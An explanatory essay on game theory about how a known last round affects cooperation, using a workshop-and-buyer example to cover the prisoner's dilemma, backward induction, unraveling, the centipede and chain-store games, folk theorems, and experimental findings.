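# When Cooperation Unravels Because the End of a Relationship Is Foreseen

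## Repeated dealings and the difference a known end makes

People, firms and states often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again. Economists and political scientists have long asked what happens to that cooperation when both sides foresee their last dealing. The question applies to workers under notice, officials in their final term and, more recently, AI agents that know when their deployment will stop.

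A workshop turns chair legs, and a furniture maker buys a batch from it every month. A dispute over one batch is too small to take to court, so each side has to rely on the other. The workshop can use seasoned wood, or save money by using green wood that will split within a year. The buyer can pay in full, or invent a complaint and withhold part of the money. For years both behave well. Then, in April, the furniture maker announces that it will close its factory and that the December batch will be the last. In December, the workshop has no January order to protect and the buyer needs no more chair legs. Each has a reason to cheat that it did not have in March, and each can work out that the other does too.

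The December order is a *foreseen ending*, meaning a last round, last day or last term that the parties know about before it arrives. If the factory had burned down in late November, the November batch would also have been the last, but the workshop would still have made it out of good wood because it would not have known the end was coming.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard model for a case like this one is the *prisoner's dilemma*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the name, along with a story about two prisoners who may each inform on the other. Two players each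 choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice when making their own. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, put dollar amounts on the outcomes, and with the workshop and its buyer as the players they look like this:

| | Buyer pays in full (cooperates) | Buyer keeps money back (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Workshop uses good wood (cooperates)** | 3 each | workshop 0, buyer 5 |
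| **Workshop uses green wood (defects)** | workshop 5, buyer 0 | 1 each |

If the buyer pays in full, the workshop gets 5 for using green wood and 3 for using good wood; if the buyer keeps money back, it gets 1 for green wood and nothing for good. The workshop therefore does better with green wood whatever the buyer does, and the buyer likewise does better by keeping money back whichever wood the workshop uses. So both defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

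The dilemma depends only on the ranking of the four payoffs, 5 above 3 above 1 above 0. Their sizes matter once players add up their payoffs over several rounds. Because 3 is more than the average of 5 and 0, two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns cheating each other.

"Cooperate" is a morally neutral term here. Two rival petrol stations that keep their prices high are cooperating with each other, and their customers would be better off if they stopped.

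The difficulty remains even when the parties act in turn, as they do in the many sales where the buyer pays after the goods arrive. The encyclopedia entry traces this point to David Hume's example of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times and who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. Once the first farmer's crop is in, he will have no reason to return the favour. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

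### What a later round is worth

Game theorists call the game played in each round of a repeated game the *stage game*. For the workshop, it is one month's order. Repetition changes the players' incentives because each can respond in later rounds to what the other does now. Axelrod invited specialists to submit programs for a computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

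Suppose the buyer plays Tit for Tat, has had no cause for complaint so far, and has two orders left to place, in November and December. If the workshop cheats in November by using green wood, it earns 5 instead of 3. The buyer then retaliates in December, and the best the workshop can do is cheat again and earn 1, when it could have earned 3 if both sides had kept cooperating. The loss of 2 in December cancels the gain of 2 in November, so cheating on both orders and cooperating on both each earn 6. With three orders left, cooperating throughout earns 9 and cheating throughout earns 7, and each further order widens the gap by 2.

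Axelrod wrote that cooperation requires the future to cast a large enough "shadow", meaning that the players need a good chance of meeting again and must care enough about the next meeting. They do not need trust or friendship. His best-known example is the trench warfare of the First World War, where small units faced each other for long periods and often refrained from shooting to kill so long as the other side did the same. A soldier in the summer of 1915 noted that it would be child's play to shell the road the enemy's ration wagons used, and that the enemy would then do the same to his side's. Axelrod also cites diamond dealers, who exchange millions of dollars' worth of stones on a handshake because they know they will deal with each other again and again. These examples show cooperation among people who expected to keep meeting, but they are little evidence of what the same soldiers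 or dealers would do once they knew when their dealings would end.

The two-order sum above left out the workshop's best plan, which is to use good wood in November for 3 and green wood in December for 5. That makes 8, compared with 6 for either of the consistent policies. The buyer cannot retaliate because there is no January order.

The buyer can make the same calculation. If the workshop becomes certain that the buyer will keep money back in December whatever happens, good conduct in November gains it nothing in December. Against a buyer who still pays in November, the workshop can then expect a total over the two months of 3 + 1 = 4 from good wood and 5 + 1 = 6 from green. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Refundable Deposits* that in the last period the players in effect face a one-shot game, regardless of the history before it. Game theorists extend the reasoning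 back from there, round by round, to the first order, though they need strong assumptions about what each player knows of the other.

The remedy that Salizzoni and colleagues propose suggests that a future supports cooperation partly by giving players something to lose. Each player may leave a refundable sum with a neutral intermediary in every period, get it all back when the game ends, and forfeit it after a deviation. A player with a deposit therefore has something to lose even in the final round. Losing the deposit in December would hurt the workshop as losing the January order used to.

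### Last-round defection and unraveling

A foreseen ending can damage cooperation in two ways, which writers on the subject often confuse. *Last-round defection* means ceasing to cooperate in the final round because nothing follows it. A workshop that sends sound legs from January to November and legs of green wood in December has defected only in the last round. *Unraveling* is the spread of defection from the last round to earlier and earlier ones. It begins when the buyer, expecting green wood in December, sees no point in paying properly in November, and the workshop, expecting that, cuts corners in October.

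Over 100 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 300 points each. If both defect only in the last round, they earn 298 each, and if both defect in every round, they earn 100 each. As a calculation in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) shows, even a player who cooperates throughout and is cheated in round 100 earns 297 points, 3 in each of the first 99 rounds, which is nearly three times the total from constant defection. In a long relationship, then, fear of being cheated in the last round is by itself a poor reason to stop cooperating earlier. It is a much stronger reason when only two or three rounds remain.

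Cooperation can also drop at the end of a game without the drop spreading to earlier rounds, or with it spreading back only a few rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that people in long games of fixed length behave much like people in games of indeterminate length, except in the final few rounds. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed the raw data of five earlier experiments in which people played the whole repeated game several times with new partners. It measured how many players cooperated in the last round separately from the round in which the first defection came. In most versions, last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. Yet in the versions with eight or ten rounds, cooperation in the opening round rose as players gained experience, so looking only at the last round would have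 given the false impression that cooperation was collapsing.

Cooperation was nevertheless unraveling in those experiments. Once players had settled on cooperating up to some round and defecting afterwards, that round moved earlier as they gained experience, often very slowly. So unraveling may happen through learning, as people who have suffered a last-round defection decide to defect earlier next time. It could also happen entirely in the players' reasoning before the first move. An observer would then see only defection from the outset, and would have some trouble telling foresight from hostility.

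For the same reason, an early collapse is weak evidence that the known end caused it. If the workshop sends a bad batch in May and the buyer retaliates in June, the relationship may be over by July even if the December closure played no part. The term "unraveling" applies only when the expected end causes the earlier defections.

### Four kinds of ending

How much damage an ending does depends a good deal on who knows of it and who controls it.

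The simplest case is an end date that both sides know, and that each knows the other knows. A landlord and a tenant whose lease ends on 30 June are in this position, and so are the workshop and its buyer after the April announcement. Each can reason about the other's last move, and each knows that the other can. But if two partners have each heard privately when the business will close, and each believes the other hasn't, both know the date but neither expects the other to act on it.

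Sometimes only one side knows. An employee has signed a contract with another firm and has not yet told her manager. She can see the last day coming and he cannot, so he goes on as before, lending her the company car and putting her on next year's project. In the terms of the table, the side that knows can take 5 at the end from a partner who is still cooperating. Whether people use such an advantage is something an experiment can test. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, had 384 students in Jena play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted between 7 and 17 rounds. Before play began, each student could ask to learn the exact length or choose to remain ignorant. Most wanted to know; about 22 percent did not. The resulting pairs cooperated as follows at the end:

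| Who knew the last round | Cooperation in the next-to-last round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 38% | 14% |
| One player | 29% | 18% |
| Neither player | 33% | 30% |

In pairs where only one player knew which round was the last, that player exploited the partner by cooperating significantly less in that round than the partner did. When neither player knew, cooperation hardly dropped. This result, in the bottom row, is less certain because there were few such pairs and many of their members had chosen not to know. Bruttel and colleagues suspect that people who make that choice are more trusting to begin with.

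Those uninformed pairs come close to a different situation, an end that may come at any time. A barber and a regular customer have no date for their last haircut. Either may move away, fall ill or go bankrupt, and they carry on under that risk from month to month. Most relationships are of this sort, as Axelrod observed, and there is no round about which the players can say that nothing will follow it. Backward reasoning has nowhere to begin, and cooperation then turns on how likely another round is. Open-endedness has its own cost, though. Among the students in Jena, the uninformed pairs started out more cooperative than the others, but from about the fifth round they fell slightly below the pairs who knew the length. The gap was not statistically significant. Bruttel and colleagues attribute it to a worry that any round might prove to be the last, which tempts people to defect before the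 other does. Over the whole game the uninformed pairs earned no more than the informed ones. (The students also knew that play could not go beyond round 17, so a strict reasoner could still have started from there and defected throughout.)

Finally, one side can sometimes cause or prevent the ending. A magazine subscriber can cancel, and a landlord can decide whether to renew the lease. Whoever has this choice can punish the other side by leaving or reward it by staying. Wilson and Wu, in *At-Will Relationships*, studied this in the laboratory by letting players walk away from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both players would receive the same payoff outside the relationship, the size of that payoff made little difference to how much they cooperated, but it did affect whether they punished a defector by leaving or by staying and defecting in return.

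An end that depends on the parties' conduct can encourage cooperation as it approaches, unlike a fixed date. A tenant who hopes for renewal has more reason to look after the flat in the last month of the lease than in the first, because the landlord is about to decide. That incentive disappears once the landlord has sold the building, because the lease will then end on 30 June whatever the tenant does.

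Endings often change from one kind to another in this way, as the furniture maker's closure did within a few months. In January closure was a risk, as it is for any firm. In February the owners decided to close but told nobody outside the firm, and for the next two months they placed orders with a workshop that did not know. In April they announced the date, so both sides knew it. If the owners had instead said that cheaper chair legs might keep the factory open, the workshop would have spent the summer trying to save its customer.

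## The argument that cooperation collapses from the last round back

After the April announcement, the workshop and its buyer both know that the December order will be the last. Game theorists solve a game like theirs by *backward induction*, in which they settle the last move first, take that result as given, and reason back one move at a time to the first. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa applied it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). By this reasoning, two rational players who know when the game ends will never cooperate, however many rounds they play. But Raiffa had run informal trials around 1950, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that neither tutored nor untutored players behaved as the argument predicts.

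### Five premises and ten rounds

The argument relies on the concept of a *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In a single prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because from any other outcome at least one player would do better by switching to defection.

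The premises are these:

1. The game has a fixed number of rounds, and both players know that number.
2. The players care only about the stated payoffs, added up over the rounds.
3. The stage game has only one Nash equilibrium.
4. Each player is rational at every point the game could reach, and so takes whichever option pays most from there on.
5. Both players believe all of this, believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. They go on believing it even after a move that the argument rules out.

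The workshop and the buyer now have ten monthly orders, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the tenth month, each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does and whatever happened in the first nine months. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each.

In the ninth month both sides know that they will get 1 each in the tenth, however they behave now, so their conduct cannot bring any later reward or extra punishment. The ninth month is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with 1 added to every payoff, which makes the payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1. Adding the same amount to each payoff does not change which choice is better, so both cheat again. In the eighth month the payoffs are 7, 5, 3 and 2. By the first month they are 14, 12, 10 and 9, and cheating is still better whatever the other side does. Each side ends with 10, whereas ten months of cooperation would have given it 30.

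Game theorists describe this outcome as the only *subgame-perfect equilibrium* of the game. The German economist Reinhard Selten defined the term in 1975. It means that the players' strategies are best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points that their own play never reaches. A Nash equilibrium requires this only along the path that play actually takes, so a player can threaten or promise anything off that path. Such threats might seem to make cooperation possible again.

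In every Nash equilibrium of the ten-round game, both players cheat in all ten rounds, as Rasmusen (2005) shows in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*. Suppose that two strategies lead to some cooperation, and that the last instance of it is the workshop supplying good wood in month seven. Both sides cheat from month eight on, so the workshop gets 1 a month. If it cheated from month seven instead, it would gain 1 or 2 that month, depending on what the buyer does, and would still get at least 1 in each of the last three months, because a player who cheats never gets less than that. The workshop would do better by changing its plan, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to any other round and to the buyer. An equilibrium strategy can include a promise to cooperate only if the promise never takes effect. For example, a player can safely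 promise someone who always cheats to cooperate for good once the other side has cooperated ten times.

Constant defection is still not the best plan against every opponent. Against a buyer who plays Tit for Tat, the workshop earns 14 over ten months by cheating throughout and 32 by using good wood for nine months and cheating in the tenth. Cheating throughout is best only if the workshop expects the buyer to cheat too.

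One side can change such expectations by binding itself in advance. Rasmusen considers a player who can commit first to the *grim strategy*, cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on. If the workshop does this, the buyer's best reply is to pay in full for nine months and cheat in the tenth, which gives the workshop 27 and the buyer 32. The workshop accepts the loss in month ten because, if it planned to cheat then, the buyer would start cheating in month nine.

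### The chain store and the centipede

Selten's chain store game (1978) applies the same logic to a firm that wants to frighten off competitors. A chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town one local rival must decide whether to open a competing shop, and the rivals decide one after another, each having seen what happened to those before. The chain can respond to a new shop by sharing the market or by starting a price war. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives the payoffs for each town:

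| What happens in the town | Rival | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The rival enters and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the last of the twenty towns, the chain has no later rivals to deter. It would earn 0 from a price war and 2 from sharing the market, so it shares. The rival expects this and enters. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot deter the twentieth rival, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all twenty rivals enter and the chain earns 40, compared with 100 if it had kept everyone out. Even a chain that fought the first ten entrants, kept out the next seven and shared with the last three would earn 41. Selten accepted the logic but expected well-informed players not to follow it, and he concluded that the explanation had to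 lie in the limits of human rationality.

In this game, Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection give different answers. Rasmusen points out that "always fight" for the chain and "never enter" for the rivals is a Nash equilibrium. No rival gains by entering against a chain that would fight, and a chain that faces no entrants never has to carry out its threat. Subgame perfection excludes this pair because once a rival has entered, fighting costs the chain 2. Deterrence in the chain store game therefore fails only if the chain would act rationally after an entry that its threat was supposed to prevent, whereas cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fails without that assumption.

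Rosenthal invented a still starker game, which later writers called the *centipede* because a version with a hundred moves looks like one when drawn as a diagram. Two players take turns, and each may stop the game or let it continue. Here is a four-move version, with payoffs that the game theorist Robert Aumann used in his work on it:

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
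| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

Each decision to continue raises the players' joint earnings by 2, but the player who continues loses 1 if the other stops next. At move 4, the last, Bob would stop, because stopping earns him 6 and continuing earns him 5. Ann foresees this, so she would stop at move 3 and earn 4 instead of 3. Bob would stop at move 2 for the same reason, also earning 4 instead of 3. Ann therefore stops at move 1, taking 2 and leaving Bob with 1, although each would have earned at least 5 if both had always continued.

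### A known length and the stated payoffs

The players need not know exactly how many rounds they will play, as long as they share knowledge of an upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this point to Gregory Kavka (1983) and gives the example of a shopkeeper, Jones, and a customer, Smith. Jones cannot make more than one sale a second and will not live a thousand years, so both can be sure that they will have fewer than a trillion dealings. If they ever reached the trillionth, they would know it was the last and would cheat. The induction could start from there, and it would imply that Smith should not trust Jones when buying a loaf of bread tomorrow.

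The argument works even without an upper limit on the number of dealings if the chance of another eventually becomes and stays small enough, because on some day the gain from cheating will outweigh anything future dealings might bring. But Smith and Jones must each work out the precise day, believe that the other has worked it out too, and believe that the other expects them to have done so. The encyclopedia uses the example to show how implausible such assumptions are over long and vague horizons. That doesn't help the workshop, because its buyer has announced a date eight months away.

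The premise about payoffs is harder to judge. Game theorists use "payoff" to include everything a player cares about, so in their sense the premise is close to true by definition. But money may not measure all of that. Suppose the owner of the workshop would feel ashamed of cheating a customer who had paid in full, and the shame would lower her payoff by 3. Cheating would then give her 2, less than the 3 she gets for honest work. If the buyer would feel equally ashamed of cheating an honest owner, each side's best reply to honesty is honesty, even in December, and cooperating in all ten rounds becomes an equilibrium.

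Cooperation still unravels, though, if only the workshop's owner has a conscience and both sides know this. The buyer still gains by cheating in December whatever the owner does, and her best reply to a cheat is still green wood, which brings her 1 when good wood brings her 0. Both therefore cheat in December, and the induction proceeds as before.

### A stage game with a second equilibrium

The induction starts because rational players have only one possible choice in the last round, whatever has happened before. Suppose instead that the workshop and its buyer have a third option, which is to trade through an agent who inspects the wood, holds the money and takes a fee. If both sign up with the agent, each gets 2.5, but if only one does, the sale falls through and both get 0.

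The stage game now has two equilibria. Mutual cheating, which gives each side 1, is still an equilibrium. Using the agent is the other, because a side that pulled out alone would fall from 2.5 to 0. Honest trade without the agent would give each side 3, but it is still not an equilibrium because either side could get 5 by cheating.

With three rounds left, the two sides can still trade honestly once. They plan to trade honestly in the first round and use the agent in the other two, but if either cheats in the first round, both will cheat for the rest of the game. A side that keeps to the plan gets 3 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 8, while one that cheats at the start gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The threat and the promise are both credible because mutual cheating and using the agent are each an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by departing from it alone. With only two rounds left, the plan fails because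 honesty brings 5.5 and cheating brings 6. A cheater loses 1.5 in each later round, so it takes two such rounds to outweigh the immediate gain of 2. Over ten rounds, the two sides can trade honestly for eight and use the agent for two, which gives each of them 29.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a general result of this kind. Under weak conditions, if the game is long enough, the players' average payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium can come close to any combination that is feasible in the stage game and gives each player at least what they could secure against hostile opponents. Economists call such results *folk theorems* because nobody is sure who thought of them first. Benoit and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, restated the condition as a requirement that each player have two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game,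 such as 1 and 2.5 in the workshop. They suggest treating any repeated game as ordinary rounds followed by an end-game, and argue that the end-game must contain a severe enough threat. The refundable deposits that Salizzoni and colleagues proposed create such a threat where the stage game lacks one.

If the two sides can talk after one of them cheats, they may agree to drop a punishment that would hurt them both. Suppose the workshop cheats in the first of the three rounds. Carrying out the punishment would give each side 2 over the remaining rounds, while forgetting the matter and using the agent would give each side 5, so both would rather forget it. A workshop that expects forgiveness can therefore get 5 in the first round and another 5 afterward, for a total of 10, which is more than the 8 it would get by dealing honestly.

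Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied which equilibria are immune to such second thoughts. They found that as the game gets longer, the payoffs from these equilibria converge either on a single point or on a connected set of efficient outcomes, where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In the example with the agent, parties who always forgive cannot sustain honest trade, but they can use the agent in every round and get 2.5 each time. This is a little less than the 3 they hoped for and much more than the 1 the backward argument predicts.

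Real relationships probably violate this premise more often than any other. Few business partners have exactly two options, and many can settle on better or worse ways of ending their dealings, each of which is stable once both partners expect it.

### Players who maximise roughly or cannot count

In a 1980 paper on cartels with long but limited lives, Roy Radner relaxed the assumption that players always choose the best option. In what economists call an *epsilon-equilibrium*, no player can gain more than some small amount by changing strategy. If the workshop and its buyer both play the grim strategy over 100 rounds, each earns 300. The most profitable switch for either is to cheat in the last round, which raises its total to 302, a gain of 0.02 a round. Players who ignore so small a gain will keep cooperating. In Benoit and Krishna's account, players who accept slightly less than the maximum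 can behave in more than one way in the last rounds, so those rounds can again be used as a threat.

The gain looks small only because the calculation spreads it over 100 rounds. In the last round, the workshop chooses between 3 and 5, and the 297 it has already earned is the same either way. Radner's near-equilibrium describes someone who chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it. It does much less to explain why someone who reconsiders every month would use good wood in December.

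In 1985, Abraham Neyman instead limited the players' memory. He modeled them as machines with a fixed number of internal states, where a machine's only memory is its current state. The grim strategy needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Cooperating for nine rounds with a cooperative partner and defecting in the tenth takes ten states, because the machine receives the same input every round and can count rounds only by changing state. In a ten-round game between machines with at most nine states, neither can wait until the last round to defect. The latest a machine can defect is round nine, which against the grim strategy yields 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, the same as cooperating throughout. Two machines that play the grim strategy are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate in all ten rounds.

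Neyman's limit does not apply to anyone who has a calendar, as the workshop does. Nash, commenting on an early experiment in which two people played the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, suggested a more believable limit, that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. Counting to a hundred is much easier than following a hundred-step argument and trusting the other player to follow it too.

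The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two reasons to doubt that results of this kind offer much comfort. The relaxed assumptions allow highly uncooperative equilibria as well as highly cooperative ones, so they show only that cooperation is possible. The results also attribute people's ability to cooperate to something they lack, rather than, as one might have hoped, to something they have.

### What a player should believe after a surprise

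Philosophers have argued most about the remaining premise, that players believe each other to be rational and go on believing it. Rosenthal tested this belief by asking his acquaintances a question. You may take a sum of money now, or let a stranger choose between nothing for both of you and a million dollars for you with one dollar for them. The stranger is very sensible, and neither of you will ever learn who the other is. If you were certain that the stranger would prefer a dollar to nothing, you would refuse any sum below a million. Everyone Rosenthal asked would have accepted less.

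He concluded that players should treat each other's future moves as risks and put probabilities on them. Even small doubts then grow as the reasoning moves back from the end. He illustrated this by supposing that a player chooses the better of two options with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, up to a maximum of 1, and that everyone knows this. In the four-move centipede above, Bob would gain 1 by stopping at move 4, so he stops with probability 0.9. For Ann at move 3, continuing is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3 and stopping is worth 4, so she stops with probability 0.78. At move 2, Bob compares 4 for stopping with about 3.64 for continuing, and stops with a probability of about 0.64. At move 1, Ann compares 2 for stopping with about 2.01 for continuing, so she should continue, even though at every later move the player is more likely to stop than to continue.

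Rosenthal admitted that his rule is only one way of forming such estimates, but the same compounding occurs in the chain store game. The last rival, in the twentieth town, gets 2 if it enters peacefully, 0 if it enters and meets a price war, and 1 if it stays out. It therefore stays out if it thinks a price war more likely than not, though it is unlikely to think so. But any doubt that the chain will accept its entry gives the chain something to gain by fighting in the nineteenth town. That gives the nineteenth rival more reason to worry, and after enough steps back the rivals stay out.

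A deeper objection is that players learn about each other as the game goes on. Suppose the workshop and the buyer have somehow cooperated for five months out of ten. According to the backward argument, the workshop should cheat in month six because a rational buyer is sure to cheat in months seven to ten. But according to the same argument, a rational buyer would never have cooperated at all, and this one has done so five times. The workshop might reasonably infer that the buyer copies whatever the workshop did last. If so, using good wood until month nine and cheating only in month ten would bring the workshop 17 over the remaining five months, while cheating in month six and making amends in month seven would bring 16. If the buyer will instead cheat from now on, using good wood in month six and green wood after that brings 4, while using green wood throughout brings 5. So if these are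 the only two possibilities, the workshop should use good wood in month six as long as it thinks the buyer is more likely to be copying.

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden raised an objection along these lines in *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989), and the economists Ken Binmore and Philip Reny did so at about the same time. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, summarises their charge that the assumptions behind the method are quite implausible, if not incoherent. The suspicion of incoherence arises because a player can exploit the belief that she is rational. If Ann continues at move 1 of the centipede, Bob may decide that she doesn't reason backwards and will continue at move 3 as well. He would then continue himself, hoping for 6 at move 4, and Ann could stop at move 3 with 4, twice what she gave up. So if Bob would react this way, it is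 rational for Ann to continue at move 1, although the backward induction argument implies that it is irrational.

Aumann (1995) replied in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* with a proof about games of *perfect information*, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. He proved that in these games, common knowledge of rationality leads to the outcome that backward induction predicts. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann required it only at the start of play, so he did not have to say what Bob would believe after an unexpected move. But he had to assume a strong form of rationality, in which each player would choose rationally at every one of their decision points, even those they know play will never reach.

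Critics objected to that last condition, and Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that the result for the centipede doesn't need it. It is enough for the players to have common knowledge at the start that each will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Suppose that, under this assumption, play could reach move 3 but no further. Bob would know at move 2 that Ann was about to stop, which would give him 3, while stopping himself would give him 4. He would therefore stop, and play could not reach move 3. The same reasoning rules out every other move after the first as the last one reached, so play must end at move 1. The proof uses only what a player does just before the supposed end of play, so it needs no assumption about what anyone would do after an impossible move.

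Aumann's theorems do not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the players choose at the same time in each round, but a similar step works there. If month seven were the last in which the workshop might cooperate, and it knew that neither side would cooperate later, it would do better to cheat from month seven on. The proof about Nash equilibria uses the same reasoning, but it assumes that the players' expectations are correct, while here this follows from common knowledge.

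Aumann cautions that the argument requires absolute certainty, and that even a belief with probability 1 is not enough. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore maintains that rational players would not necessarily keep using backward induction after someone had departed from it, and he believes that most specialists now accept this. The two positions are compatible, because Aumann describes players so certain of each other that no departure ever occurs, while Binmore asks what players should do after one. Binmore's question is more useful for the workshop and its buyer, who are only fairly confident in each other's reasoning.

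The answer that backward induction gives depends on how a player interprets a surprising move. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) shows that, in games of perfect information, the method requires only that each player know that the players will be rational at later points, not that they were rational at earlier ones. A player who regards every surprising move as an accident can satisfy this condition, because an accident is no evidence of how anyone will play later.

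Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, built a logic on a similar idea. In it, players reassess one another's rationality after each move, so the claim that they are rational can become true even after everyone has learned that it was false. Bob can see Ann make a foolish move and still expect her to play well from then on. The backward induction argument then holds, but the workshop would have to regard five months of prompt and full payment as five unrelated mistakes.

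## Uncertain endings and doubts about the other player

Backward induction works only if both sides know which round is last and each is sure that the other cares only about the stated payoffs. Business partners seldom have either kind of certainty. Until April the workshop had no date for its last order, and even after the announcement it cannot rule out that the buyer treats others as they treat him. Either doubt can make cooperation rational even for players who care only about money.

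### An end that may come at any time

The *continuation probability* is the chance, after any round, that another round follows. The *ending risk* is one minus that probability. Suppose the workshop and its buyer both play the grim strategy, so neither ever forgives cheating. A side that cheats gains 2 this month, getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later month, getting 1 instead of 3. Cheating therefore leaves it better off only if it expects fewer than one further order.

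If the continuation probability is *w*, the expected number of further orders is *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …, or *w*/(1 − *w*), which reaches 1 when *w* is 0.5. The same threshold follows directly from the payoffs, as (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from cheating an honest partner and from mutual cheating.

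No threat can bring the threshold for steady cooperation below 0.5, because a player who always cheats gets at least 1 a round, and the grim strategy already holds a cheat to 1 in every later round. Milder threats sustain cooperation only if the future counts for more. A workshop that cheats a Tit for Tat buyer once and then makes amends gains 2 this month and loses 3 the next, so the next month must count for at least two thirds as much as this one. Constant cheating by both sides is also an equilibrium at any continuation probability.

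With a continuation probability of 0.9, the relationship lasts ten orders on average, the same length as the fixed run in which the backward argument ruled out all cooperation. In the fixed run, the number of orders still to come falls from nine to none. In the uncertain one, it averages nine in the first month and still averages nine in the fortieth, if the two sides get that far. They have only a 39 percent chance of reaching a tenth order, but if they do, a cheat has as much to lose then as in the first month.

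| Ending risk per month | Further orders expected | Expected loss from cheating once | Immediate gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 98 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2 |

As the ending risk rises from 2 to 30 percent, neither side has a reason to change its conduct, but the margin by which cooperating beats cheating shrinks. At 10 percent, cooperation would survive a month in which cheating brought an extra 15, but at 30 percent an extra 5 would end it. Past 50 percent, it fails in an ordinary month. An observer who saw only the two sides' conduct would see no change for a long time, then a sudden break.

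Players may also value later money less than money now. The weight of the future is then patience multiplied by the continuation probability. Suppose the workshop is short of cash and values next month's money at 90 percent of this month's. At an ending risk of 40 percent the weight is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the workshop still deals honestly. At 45 percent it is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, and the workshop cheats, even if the buyer is perfectly patient, because the grim strategy needs both sides to be above the threshold. Impatience and ending risk are interchangeable in the formula, but people may respond to them differently. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) produced the same overall discount rate in several ways, and found more defection and less use of the grim strategy where players could expect to interact for longer.

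These calculations assume that the risk stays constant. If both sides know that it will reach 80 percent in March and stay there, February is effectively the last round, and the backward argument starts there.

### A date the relationship cannot outlast

The formula also assumes that another round is always possible. If both sides know of an upper limit on the number of rounds, the backward argument applies from that limit, as it did for Smith and Jones, even when the relationship is unlikely to last that long. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.9, but the buyer's factory stands on land that the city will clear after twenty months. The two sides have a 14 percent chance of reaching a twentieth order, but since both would cheat on it, they cheat in month nineteen and in every earlier month.

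The unraveling argument requires the ending date to be common knowledge, so cooperation may be possible when it is not. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Neyman showed that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) studied partners who each privately know a date by which their partnership must end, and found that cooperation can survive even when their information comes arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the ending time.

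Suppose Ann has heard that the firm will close by December, but she thinks Bob may have heard January. She will still cheat in December. But if Bob expects January, he may be willing to cooperate in December with a partner who has behaved well, so Ann can gain by cooperating in November. The backward induction from the last round depended on her being certain that she could not. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, describe an experiment by Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke that fits this account. When players were uncertain of the number of rounds, cooperation broke down closer to the end than when everyone knew the number, and many players went on cooperating after learning privately how many rounds remained.

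### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

Every laboratory game has a latest possible end, because the experimenter must eventually send people home. Selten and two colleagues objected in 1997 that experiments therefore cannot reproduce an open-ended game. Dal Bó (2005) replied in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* that players probably suspect the session must stop to about the same degree whatever odds of another round the experimenter announces, so higher odds still raise their expectation of another round.

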